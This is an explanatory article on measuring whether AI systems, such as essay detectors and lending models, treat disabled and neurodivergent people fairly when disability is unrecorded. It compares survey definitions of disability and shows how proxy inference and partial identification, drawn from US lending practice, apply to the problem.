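# Testing AI systems for fairness to disabled, chronically ill and neurodivergent people when those attributes are not recorded

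## Why disability often goes unrecorded, and four ways to test for fairness without it

A fairness test of an AI system usually compares groups of people. An evaluator sorts people by sex, race or age and checks whether the system approves, rejects or misjudges some groups more often than others. Such a difference is called a disparity. To sort people this way, the evaluator needs a record of who belongs to which group, and there is often no such record for disability, chronic illness or neurodivergence (autism, ADHD, dyslexia and other differences in how people think and take in information). A characteristic that matters for fairness but is missing from the evaluator's data is called an unrecorded attribute.

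In 2023 Moira Olmsted, an online student at Central Methodist University, got a zero for a reading summary. Her professor told her that an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, had flagged it. Olmsted replied that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way that software might mistake for AI output (Davalos and Yin, 2024, *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*). She got the grade changed, but the professor warned her that another flag would be treated like plagiarism. Turnitin, which makes the detector Olmsted says the professor used, says it wrongly flags under 1% of documents and that its internal tests show no false accusations of students who write in a second language. It could not run the same check for neurodivergent students because it has no access to medical histories.

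Olmsted's explanation may be right, but one student's essay is not enough to confirm it. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) looked for a pattern in about 60,000 Reddit posts. They had no diagnoses either, so they treated posts in 13 forums for autistic people as "likely-autistic" and compared them with posts from 12 general forums. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the others. Because short posts are flagged more often, they repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words, and the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small and comes from one old detector, but Chambers and Kelley suspect the true gap is larger because the general forums also contain autistic people who never mention it. They would be right if the writers placed in the wrong group otherwise resemble the rest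 of their true group, though differences in topic between the forums could push the figure either way.

### Three separate difficulties

Disclosing a disability or condition to a system or organisation can put people at a disadvantage. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) cites a field experiment in which mentioning a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome in a cover letter brought 26% fewer positive replies from employers, although neither was likely to affect the work. In VentureBeat, Trewin, a researcher at IBM, described three students applying for internships. One kept quiet about a disability, one had to reveal his to get accommodations, and one put hers on her résumé to filter out employers who would hold it against her. Because people make different choices about disclosure, disability data will be incomplete even when organisations ask for it.

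Many people also do not call themselves disabled. In one survey, 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment, but only 12% identified as a person with a disability. The survey is cited in *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties organisation. Surveys also define disability differently. Other people have no diagnosis to report. Chambers and Kelley cite an estimate that 80% of autistic women were still undiagnosed at 18.

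Institutions also leave disability unrecorded, because many never ask about it and some ask badly. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) quotes a person whose form had no option for depression, anxiety or panic disorder, and who could not continue without falsely declaring that they had no disability. Aboulafia and colleagues point to surveys that skip group homes and prisons, and to questionnaires that do not work with screen readers, the software that reads a page aloud to blind users. The law restricts some questions, such as those US employers ask job applicants, and companies are often more cautious than they legally have to be. According to the non-profit Partnership on AI, most corporate legal and policy teams advise against collecting sensitive demographic data unless a law requires it. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed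 38 people who work in or near algorithmic fairness and found that they often lacked the data they felt they needed, which the available fairness tools almost always required.

Even with a complete register of disabled people, an evaluator would face within-group variation, because the people on it would have little in common. A deaf person and a person with chronic fatigue meet different barriers, and so may two people with the same diagnosis. One person's barriers can also change over time. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) note in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* that the timing of medication can strengthen or dampen a tremor, so a gesture recognition system might work for someone in the morning and fail in the afternoon.

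AI systems also seldom receive disability as a stated fact. They more often receive indirect signs of it, such as a gap in employment, a speech pattern, a claims code or the time someone took over a task. Guo and colleagues observe that websites use completion time to tell humans from bots, and that online labour markets use it to weed out spammers. Screen readers, switch controls and dyslexia all change that time. Leaving disability out of the data, which Trewin discusses as "fairness through unawareness", therefore does not guarantee fairness. Nor can an evaluator simply infer disability from these signs, since a slow answer could be due to a screen reader, a motor impairment, dyslexia or a bad internet connection.

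### The early papers, and the argument about outliers

Research on bias in AI had concentrated on race, gender and age when Trewin published her position paper in November 2018. After researchers found that face analysis had far higher error rates for black women than for white men, IBM rebalanced its training data and cut the disparity by an order of magnitude. Trewin argued that this remedy would not carry over easily to disability. There is no list of disabilities that developers could balance in the same way. Disabled people are also often statistical outliers, whose records do not fit the recurring patterns that a machine-learning model learns. Developers may discard such records as noise. If they keep them, there may be too few people with a given type and severity of disability for the model to learn anything, and a model complex enough to fit their records may also learn details peculiar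 to those few people.

At a 2019 workshop, Guo and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, applied the argument to face, speech, gesture and text systems. They described many of the failures as hypotheses that still needed testing. They also noted that progress on recognising deaf speech had come from models fitted to particular speakers, which works around the outlier problem but creates a two-tier service.

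The argument seems strongest for systems that learn from voices, faces and movements. It applies less to a timed online test, where the remedy is to make the test accessible or stop timing it. Extra data can still be useful, and Aboulafia and colleagues hold that incomplete disability data may be better than none.

Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, objected to framing the problem as one of fairness. Even if software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour worked equally well for every sex and race, it would still reinforce psychiatrists' authority over who counts as autistic, and comparing error rates would not reveal that. A system can therefore pass a fairness test even if nobody should have built it, but a person in Olmsted's position still has reason to want the error rate. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection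 Law Shape AI Fairness*, argued that disability needs its own approach because discrimination and data protection law treat it differently from other characteristics.

### The measures

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 essays by members of one group and the evaluator knows who wrote each essay, which is rarely true in practice. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
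| AI wrote the essay | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| The student wrote the essay | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

- The selection rate is the share of everybody to whom the system gives the result in question, here a flag: 108 of 1,000, or 10.8%. In hiring the result would be a welcome one, such as an interview.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent students whom the detector flags: 18 of 900, or 2%.
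- The false negative rate is the share of AI-written essays that the detector misses: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct: 90 of 108, or about 83%.

A detector can have the same error rates for two groups but different positive predictive values. If AI wrote only 50 essays in a second group of 1,000, and both error rates stay the same, the detector raises 45 correct flags and 19 false ones, and its positive predictive value drops to 70%. A flag is therefore weaker evidence against a member of the second group.

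An evaluator compares groups by taking differences between these rates. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) uses Ŷ = 1 to mean that the system gives the result, Y = 1 to mean that the result is correct for that person, and A for the person's group. The gap in selection rates, or demographic parity gap, is the largest value of Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) across groups minus the smallest. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the gap in false positive rates, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), and the gap in true positive rates, which are one minus the false negative rates. Every term in both gaps depends on A, which is not recorded.

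The true label, Y, can also be missing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT's release, which students must have written themselves. It gives no false negative rate, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. A false positive rate also applies only to the detector it was measured on. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), rates on the same human-written academic texts ranged from under 1% to nearly 100% across detectors.

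### Why a group average can mislead

Even with A in hand, the pooled figure for disabled people can be a poor guide. Imagine a system that fails 5% of non-disabled people. It also fails 5% of nine-tenths of disabled people, and 50% of the remaining tenth, perhaps those who use a screen reader. The pooled failure rate for disabled people is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%.

The pooled rate of 9.5% is an average that matches no individual's risk. Most disabled people fare exactly as well as everybody else, while a tenth of them suffer more than half of the group's failures (50 of every 95). A reader who saw only the pooled rate would conclude that the system is somewhat worse for disabled people in general, and might look for a general remedy. The rate also depends on the make-up of the sample. If the badly served people were 2% of the disabled group instead of 10%, it would be 5.9%, which an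 evaluator could easily put down to chance.

Trewin gives a hiring example in which an AI system picks 20 of 1,000 job applicants for interview. Fifty of the applicants are disabled, so equal selection rates require the system to pick one of them. Five of the 50 use screen readers or magnifiers on an online test that is not fully accessible, and their slow answers rule them out. If the system picks one of the other 45 disabled applicants, the selection rates are still equal.

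The five are too few to test separately. At a selection rate of 2%, chance alone would leave out all five about nine times in ten. Trewin concluded that testing every subgroup is impractical. An evaluator needs a reason other than the counts to look at screen-reader users in particular.

### Four methods

*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a CDT guide, covers groups of every kind. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the guide's main approaches as direct collection, observation and inference, proxies, auxiliary datasets and cohort discovery, with synthetic data and qualitative research as further tools. A convenient way to sort the options for disability is by where knowledge of the group comes from. The evaluator can estimate it, get it from the people themselves, invent it, or start without it.

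Proxy inference uses recorded information (a proxy), such as a diagnosis code, to estimate who belongs to an unrecorded group, or how likely each person is to belong. Chambers and Kelley used people's choice of forum as a proxy for autism. A proxy's sensitivity is the share of true group members it identifies, and its positive predictive value is the share of the people it identifies who are true members. Choice of forum probably has a high positive predictive value, since most posters on those forums say they are autistic, but a low sensitivity, since many autistic people post elsewhere or not at all. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. When the data cannot support a single figure for a disparity, partial identification gives the range of figures consistent with the data.

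Self-identification is a person's own answer when asked whether they have a disability or condition. Some surveys instead ask functional questions, about difficulty with activities such as seeing, walking or remembering. Both approaches risk non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) makes this point about optional questions on sexual orientation, and people who fear discrimination for a disability have the same reason not to answer. An evaluator can also use a recruited panel, a group of people who identify as members of the group being studied and who use, test or judge the system. If fifty autistic students wrote essays under supervision, the evaluator would know both that the writers were autistic and that they had written the essays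 themselves. But at the rates Chambers and Kelley found, fifty essays would produce less than one false flag on average, far too few for a useful comparison.

A synthetic persona is an invented applicant, patient or user whose stated attributes the evaluator controls. Two résumés can be identical except for one line about a disability, and if the system consistently ranks one lower, that line is the cause. This method identifies causes more clearly than the others, but it only tests how a system reacts to what somebody states. Olmsted had stated nothing to the detector, so an evaluator reproducing her case would have to imitate autistic writing, and it is not clear what to imitate. Detectors tend to flag text with predictable wording, but Chambers and Kelley found autistic writing about as predictable as the general posts, or slightly less.

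Outcome monitoring tracks a deployed system's decisions, errors, appeals and complaints. It can begin before anybody knows who is disabled, and it can reveal failures that no evaluator thought to test for. It would pick up events such as Olmsted's protest and the case of Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University with ADHD and language and auditory processing disorders. Turnitin rated one of his essays 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors classed it as human-written. In January 2026 a judge ordered the university to clear his record. Newsday reported that his family spent a six-figure sum on the case. Few students could afford that, and many who are falsely flagged may never connect the flag with a disability, so complaint counts are a poor estimate of how often a system fails. Aboulafia and colleagues add that without disability data it is hard to tell whether such cases are isolated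 or part of a pattern.

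## Three survey definitions of disability applied to the same adults

An evaluator who asks people about disability must choose a question, and that choice determines who is counted as disabled. Rennane and Morris (2025), in *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, compared three common measures on one panel of US adults, so the differences they found mainly reflect the questions rather than differences in who was surveyed.

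One measure is the self-identification question "Do you consider yourself to be a person with a disability?" The other two are sets of six functional questions. Most federal surveys use the set from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly household survey. The other set is the Washington Group Short Set, written by a United Nations group of national statistical agencies set up to make disability figures comparable between countries. *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* (Steinweg, Young and colleagues, 2023) compares the wording.

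| Activity | Census questions | Washington Group questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Blind, or serious difficulty even with glasses | Difficulty, even with glasses |
| Hearing | Deaf, or serious difficulty | Difficulty, even with a hearing aid |
| Thinking | Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions because of a condition | Difficulty remembering or concentrating |
| Walking | Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | Difficulty walking or climbing steps |
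| Self-care | Difficulty dressing or bathing | Difficulty washing all over or dressing |
| Errands | Difficulty doing errands alone because of a condition | Not included |
| Communicating | Not included | Difficulty understanding or being understood |

The cut-offs differ more than the wording. The Census questions are yes-or-no, and a person who answers yes to any of them counts as disabled. The Washington Group questions offer four answers: no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, and cannot do at all. A person counts as disabled if they give either of the last two answers for at least one activity. Someone who has "some difficulty" walking, and no greater difficulty with any other activity, is not disabled by the Washington Group's definition but may well answer yes to the Census question.

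In June 2023, Rennane and Morris asked members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative online panel, the self-identification and Washington Group questions. Panel members had answered the Census questions in another survey that April. Linking the two surveys gave answers to all three sets of questions for 7,950 people. Of those aged 18 to 69, 1,411 counted as disabled under at least one measure.

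### Who each measure counts

| Share of adults | Washington Group | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled by the functional questions | 10% | nearly 20% |
| Disabled by the functional questions and by self-identification | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| Disabled by self-identification only | 11% | 5.8% |
| Disabled by either | 21% | 26% |

Just under 18% of adults call themselves disabled. The Washington Group questions miss nearly two-thirds of them, and the Census questions miss about a third. Both sets also identify people as disabled who do not call themselves disabled. These people make up about 3% of adults under the Washington Group questions and 8% under the Census questions.

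The people who call themselves disabled but fall below the Washington Group cut-off are often in poor health. Fifty-seven percent are often in pain, 42% receive Social Security disability benefits, and only 32% work. When they describe their disability, 59% call it physical and 29% mental. Most have "some difficulty" with at least one activity, but 14% report no difficulty with any. Rennane and Morris suggest this group includes people with back problems or chronic fatigue, and people whose condition comes and goes or causes little trouble with the right support.

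By contrast, among people whom the Washington Group questions count as disabled but who do not call themselves disabled, 62% work and only 4% receive the benefits. They are more likely than those who only self-identify to be women (70% against 50%) and to be Hispanic (24% against 12%). Their most common difficulty is remembering (47%), followed by seeing and hearing. The equivalent group for the Census questions is much the same. People who count as disabled on both kinds of measure are the worst off, and around 60% describe their health as fair or poor.

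Because these characteristics are correlated, Rennane and Morris also ran a regression on everyone who counted as disabled under any of the measures. With the other characteristics held constant, women, Hispanic people and people in work were less likely to identify themselves as disabled. People in disability programmes, people in frequent pain or poor physical health, graduates, Asian people and LGBTQIA+ people were more likely to do so.

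In the Census comparison, unlike the Washington Group one, two months passed between the answers, so some of the mismatch may come from people changing their answers. *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability* (Hall, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which more than half of those who answered yes to a Census question did so inconsistently over time. An online panel also probably has too few people with intellectual disabilities, and the phrase "a person with a disability" may put off those who prefer "disabled person".

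### Conditions that functional questions miss

Hall and colleagues studied 2,164 adults aged 18 to 64 who had all reported a condition, impairment or disability that affected their daily activities or required special equipment. They counted how many of these people each set of functional questions failed to identify.

| Main condition, in the respondent's own judgement | Census questions miss | Washington Group questions miss |
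|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | 31.6% | 53.4% |
| Mental illness | 22.7% | 58.7% |
| Neurological | 14.0% | 37.0% |
| Intellectual or cognitive | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Physical or mobility | 12.1% | 26.3% |
| Developmental | 11.6% | 34.9% |
| Sensory | 3.2% | 24.7% |
| Everybody | 19.5% | 43.1% |

The Census questions thus have a sensitivity of about 80% in this sample, and the Washington Group questions about 57%. The people missed included some with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, multiple sclerosis and heart failure. Neither set asks about pain, fatigue or mood. The word "difficulty" can also lead the questions to miss people, because someone who never uses stairs, or who has enough help with bathing, may truthfully report none.

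Hall and colleagues recruited respondents through more than seventy disability organisations, conferences and meetings, and through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The respondents were more educated and more often female than disabled adults in general. The sample included nobody over 64, and probably few people with severe intellectual disabilities or without steady internet access.

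Recruitment does not seem to explain the result, though. *Comparative performance of disability measures* (Landes, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined people in the National Health Interview Survey, a large federal survey, who named a condition that limited their activities. Of those who named depression, anxiety or an emotional problem, the Census questions identified 80.3% as disabled and the Washington Group questions 46.1%. The Washington Group questions also missed about a third of the people who named a vision or hearing problem, although they ask about both directly.

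A lower cut-off would count more people as disabled. When Hall and colleagues counted "some difficulty" as a disability, the Washington Group questions missed only 4.4% of their sample. But everyone in that sample had already reported a disability, so the figure doesn't measure how many non-disabled people the lower cut-off would wrongly include. In interviews for the Census Bureau, people who chose "some difficulty" ranged from those with an outdated glasses prescription to adults on disability benefits.

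Another remedy is to ask about conditions directly. *Counting everyone* (Hall, Goddard and colleagues, 2024) tried a single question about any health condition, mental health condition or disability lasting six months or more. It identified 97.4% of the 1,916 respondents, while the Census questions identified 88.8%. It missed 1.7% of people with a mental illness, while the Census questions missed 17.8%. These rates overstate how well both measures perform, because the sample included only people who answered yes to one or the other. A question this broad would also include many people with a well-controlled condition, whom most AI systems would have no reason to treat differently.

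### The Census Bureau's proposal

In October 2023 the Census Bureau proposed replacing its disability questions with a version of the Washington Group set. In its earlier field test, covering 120,000 addresses, the old questions classed 13.9% of the population as disabled and the new ones 8.1%. Steinweg and colleagues reported both figures and still recommended the change. They argued that the new questions identify people with more severe and more similar levels of difficulty, that graded answers give more information than a yes or no, and that other countries use the same set.

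Many disabled people and researchers feared that a 40% drop in the count of disabled people would threaten the funding that depends on it. The proposal also covered other topics, but most of the more than 12,000 comments on it were about concerns with the disability questions. In February 2024 the Census Bureau announced in *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* (2024) that it would keep the existing questions for 2025. Robert Santos, then the bureau's director, later extended the promise to 2026 and said the questions would not change after that without the disability community's input, according to Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions* (2024).

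The old questions are still in use despite widespread dissatisfaction. In *Make It Count* (2026), the National Disability Rights Network asks for better ones before the 2030 census and says the present set does not match how people experience disability. Landes's comparison was possible because the National Health Interview Survey asks about conditions. Officials expect to cut that survey's adult health questions from 490 to between 200 and 225 by 2028, according to ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026). Evaluators may then find it harder to check what the short sets miss.

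### The same decisions under five definitions

Suppose a lender's AI system approves everyone who has a job and refuses everyone else. This rule is cruder than any real lender's, but it lets us use Rennane and Morris's employment figures as approval rates. Suppose also that 690 out of 1,000 adults work. The 690 is invented, and the other figures are Rennane and Morris's, rounded.

The Washington Group questions class 100 of the 1,000 as disabled. Of these, 66 also call themselves disabled, and 20% of them work. The other 34 do not, and 62% of them work. The approval rate for disabled people is therefore

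(66 × 20% + 34 × 62%) / 100 = 34%.

That accounts for about 34 of the 690 approvals. The remaining 656 go to the other 900 adults, whose approval rate is 73%, so the gap is 39 percentage points. The same calculation for the other definitions gives the rest of the table.

| Who counts as disabled | Number | Approval rate, disabled | Approval rate, everybody else | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
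| Washington Group questions | 100 | 34% | 73% | 39 |
| Census questions | 199 | 37% | 77% | 40 |
| Self-identification | 177 | 28% | 78% | 50 |
| Census questions or self-identification | 257 | 38% | 80% | 42 |
| Census questions and self-identification | 119 | 22% | 75% | 53 |

The system's decisions are the same under every definition, but the gap ranges from 39 to 53 points. The number of people a definition covers does not predict the gap. The Census questions cover twice as many people as the Washington Group questions, but the gaps are practically the same. A one-point difference is not meaningful here because the 62% comes from only 236 respondents. Self-identification covers fewer people than the Census questions but gives a gap ten points wider.

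The gap may be wider because people who call themselves disabled have conditions that do more to keep them out of work. Their higher rates of benefit receipt and poor health support this explanation. But having a job may also make a person with the same condition less likely to call themselves disabled, and the regression provides weak evidence for this. In that case, the outcome partly determines who is in the group, and self-identification overstates the system's effect on people with a given condition. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

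A different system could reverse the order. Many people with poor memories would fail to complete an online claims process that requires them to remember a long series of steps. Difficulty remembering is the most common problem among people who count as disabled under the functional questions but do not call themselves disabled. Self-identification would put those people in the comparison group, where their failures would make the gap look smaller.

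### Which definition an evaluator should use

Rennane and Morris think the choice of definition depends on the purpose. They would count anyone who meets either kind of definition to measure the size of the disabled population, and only those who meet both to find the people in greatest need. A fairness test instead checks whether a system treats some people worse because of a disability, and each of four definitions has some merit for that purpose.

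Functional questions are the natural choice when the harm happens at the point of use. An online test that does not work with a screen reader shuts out people who cannot see the screen, whatever their diagnosis and whether or not they call themselves disabled. Functional questions also let an evaluator compare a sample with national figures. They are poorly suited to other harms. A résumé screener that marks down gaps in employment is likely to hurt people whose illness has interrupted their work, and functional questions miss chronic and psychiatric conditions most often. They are also an unreliable way to identify neurodivergent people. Neither set of questions covers reading or sensitivity to noise, so a dyslexic or autistic person counts only if they report enough trouble with one of the listed activities.

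Self-identification lets people judge for themselves whether they are disabled, and it includes some people with fluctuating or well-managed conditions. It may also be more closely related to experiences of discrimination. A 2023 study cited by Hall and colleagues found that people who identified as disabled were more likely to report unfair treatment in health care. But whether people identify as disabled varies with sex, ethnicity and employment, even among people in similar health. An evaluator who relies on self-identification will tend to leave out disabled people who are women, Hispanic or employed, which is a problem in a test of fairness.

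A diagnosis is easier for an outsider to check, and an evaluator with access to health insurance data can look for it in claims codes. But many disabled people never get a diagnosis, and people with the same diagnosis may face different barriers.

The US legal definition of disability, which matters most when the question is whether an organisation has broken the law, is much wider than the surveys' definitions. Since 2008 the Americans with Disabilities Act has covered conditions that substantially limit a major bodily function, such as normal cell growth, and it also protects people with a record of an impairment. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (Social Security Bulletin, 2026) reports that the Census questions identify fewer than 40% of working-age adults who have ever had cancer, diabetes, epilepsy or major depression. Adding those four conditions would raise the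 disabled share of 18- to 64-year-olds from 11% to roughly 27%. That figure is approximate because no single survey covers all four conditions, and it includes people who have recovered. A pooled rate for such a large group can also easily hide poor results for a minority within it.

An evaluator should probably choose the definition that fits how the system is likely to do harm. A functional definition suits an inaccessible interface, a history of illness suits a résumé screener, and legal status suits a compliance audit. If it is unclear how the harm would occur, the evaluator can ask functional, identity and condition questions together and report the disparity under each. Prevalence should also be reported under each definition, because uncertainty about how many users are disabled carries over into any analysis of whether they complain unusually often. The evaluator should name the main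 definition before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise the lender in the example could correctly report a 39-point gap while its critics correctly report a 53-point one.

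## Inferring race in US lending, and what the method would need for disability

All the survey definitions depend on asking people a question. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its rulebook, Regulation B, generally forbid US lenders to ask applicants about race, except for home mortgages and in a few other cases. To check car loans and credit cards for racial discrimination, regulators therefore estimated race from other information. Researchers have studied this form of proxy inference more closely than any other, and its record is a guide to what an evaluator would need to infer disability.

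### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method of inferring race in US lending is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 using health plan data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer credit, described its own version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

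1. Look up the applicant's surname in a Census Bureau list of 151,671 names, which gives the share of people with each name who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. On that list 73% of Smiths are non-Hispanic white, so any Smith starts with a 73% probability of being white.
2. Match the address to a census block group, which is a small neighbourhood, or to a zip code if the address is imprecise.
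3. For each racial group, work out what share of the group's adults nationwide live in that area.
4. Multiply each group's surname probability by its share from step 3, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

For simplicity, suppose there are only two groups, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white adults and 4 in 100,000 of all other adults. For a Smith who lives there, the two products are 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 and 0.27 × 4 = 1.08. The probability that this Smith is white is 0.73 / 1.81, or about 40%.

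The multiplication treats surname and address as independent within each racial group. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Greengard and Gelman of the error this causes. They proposed using state voter files, which show how often each surname occurs in each place.

The CFPB tested BISG on 216,798 mortgage applications that did record race. It had to drop 12% of them, nearly all because the surname was not on the list. Among the rest, when a Black applicant was compared with an applicant of another race, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The equivalent figures were 94% to 97% for Hispanic, white and Asian applicants, but only 68% for American Indian and multiracial applicants. Random guessing would score 50%. BISG also estimated that 7.5% of applicants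 were Black, when the true figure was 6.2%. The CFPB thinks this is probably because the census describes the whole population, and mortgage applicants are whiter.

### The Ally settlement

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered Ally, one of the largest US car lenders, to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty. Ally set a minimum interest rate for each loan based on risk, let the car dealer add a markup, and shared the extra revenue with the dealer. According to the CFPB, the agencies concluded that more than 235,000 African-American, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than white borrowers in similar positions. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) note in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that BISG supported the analysis behind the case.

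Ally settled but said its own analysis showed no "measurable discrimination by auto dealers", as Fox Business reported in *Ally to Pay $98M in Lending Discrimination Settlement*. A lenders' trade group, the American Financial Services Association, then commissioned a study that found significant bias and high error rates in BISG. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology*, one of the study's main findings concerned counting people as African American if their BISG probability reaches 80%. The CFPB said it used the probabilities themselves rather than such a cut-off.

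US policy has since turned against this kind of test. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule stating that ECOA does not authorise liability for disparate impact, meaning harm to a group from a policy that is neutral on its face (CFPB, *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank*). The agency had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

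The change matters less for disability than for race because ECOA does not list disability, though it does protect people whose income comes from public assistance. The Fair Housing Act does list disability, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the new rule leaves disparate-impact liability under that act and state law untouched. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to know whether its system disadvantages disabled applicants.

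### Labels and probabilities can both mislead

An analyst can use BISG probabilities in two ways. One is to give each person a label, for instance by counting everyone with at least an 80% probability of being Hispanic as Hispanic. The other is to split each person between groups, so that someone with an 80% probability counts as 0.8 of a Hispanic applicant and 0.2 of a non-Hispanic one.

In the CFPB's mortgage data, adding up the probabilities gave 11,516 Hispanic applicants, 4% more than the true number of 11,073. The 80% cut-off gave 8,314, which is 25% too few. Of those applicants, 7,230 were Hispanic, so the label had a positive predictive value of 87% but a sensitivity of only 65%.

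Counting a group correctly is easier than measuring how a system treats it. In an invented example, a lender wants to know whether its AI system disadvantages disabled applicants. It has a proxy, such as a long gap in employment, that flags 20% of applicants. It knows from an outside source that 60% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people are disabled. The system approves 50% of flagged applicants and 70% of the others.

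| Out of 1,000 applicants | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Disabled | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Approved | 100 | 560 | 660 |

If the lender treats every flagged person as disabled and everyone else as non-disabled, the gap in approval rates is 50% − 70% = −20 percentage points.

Weighting by probability gives a different answer. It assumes that disabled people have the same approval rate as everyone else with the same flag status. The approval rate for disabled people is then

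(120 × 50% + 80 × 70%) / 200 = 58%,

and the rate for the other 800 is (80 × 50% + 720 × 70%) / 800 = 68%. The gap is −10 points.

Either figure could be wrong, depending on why flagged applicants do worse. If the system penalises the employment gap itself, whoever has it, weighting is correct and labelling gives twice the true approval gap. The system might instead pick up disability through other traces and treat disabled people alike whether or not they have the flag. The approval rates that fit the table would then be 34% for disabled people and 74% for everybody else, a true gap of −40 points. Labelling would give half of that gap and weighting a quarter.

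This may explain why the evidence on BISG seems contradictory. The CFPB warned that cut-offs can make a disparity look smaller, while Kallus and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which imputed race tended to exaggerate it. This is likely to happen when a neighbourhood affects the outcome for everybody who lives there. Weighting can understate a disparity in a case like Ally's, where the dealer may have met the customer. If dealers charged Black customers more than white customers with the same surname and neighbourhood, weighting would miss that part of the difference. *Imputing Race*, which compares methods on government-backed business loans whose recipients reported their race, also warns that the choice of method can change a study's conclusions.

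### Why the disparity cannot be pinned down

Kallus and colleagues showed that the problem comes from the data and that a better formula cannot remove it. They considered an evaluator with two datasets, one containing the proxies and the system's decisions, and the other containing the proxies and group membership. The evaluator cannot link individual records between the two.

The lender in the example knows how many flagged applicants are disabled and how many the system approved, but not how many are both. Different values for that missing number fit the data, and they produce different disparities. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show which value is correct. Kallus and colleagues proved that this problem generally applies to gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and several other measures, unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome, or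 the evaluator is willing to add assumptions.

The data do limit the possible answers, which is where partial identification comes in. For a given proxy value, let p be the approval rate and a the share of people who are disabled. The share who are both disabled and approved must lie between

max(0, p + a − 1) and min(p, a).

The upper limit holds because the overlap cannot be larger than either group. The lower limit holds because two groups whose shares add up to more than 100% must overlap by at least the excess.

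For flagged applicants, p = 0.5 and a = 0.6, so the overlap is between 10% and 50% of them, or 20 to 100 people. For unflagged applicants, p = 0.7 and a = 0.1, so the overlap is between 0% and 10%, or 0 to 80 people. The system therefore approved between 20 and 180 of the 200 disabled applicants.

- If it approved 20, the rate for disabled people is 10%. The other 640 approvals went to the 800 non-disabled people, whose rate is 80%. The gap is −70 points.
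- If it approved 180, the rate for disabled people is 90%. The remaining 480 approvals give everybody else a rate of 60%. The gap is +30 points.

So the lender cannot tell from these data whether its system favours disabled people or disadvantages them. Without the flag, knowing only that 20% of applicants are disabled and 66% were approved, it could have placed the gap in approval rates anywhere from −82.5 to +42.5 percentage points. The flag narrows that range by only a fifth, even though flagged applicants are six times as likely to be disabled.

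Real data gave similar results. Kallus and colleagues took 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 and hid the applicants' race. They used county and income as proxies, since the public data contain no surnames. When they compared each racial group with the rest, every range contained the true gap but also included zero.

They had more success with an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, in data on 4,891 patients. Their proxies were genetic variants that are closely related to both race and the dose a patient needs. These were enough to show that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who needed one.

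### Ways to narrow the range

An evaluator can narrow the range by making stronger assumptions. If disability and approval are unrelated among people with the same proxy value, the weighted figure of −10 is correct. This assumption would hold for a system whose only input was the flag. Kallus and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases, because a few proxies seldom capture everything that connects a group with an outcome.

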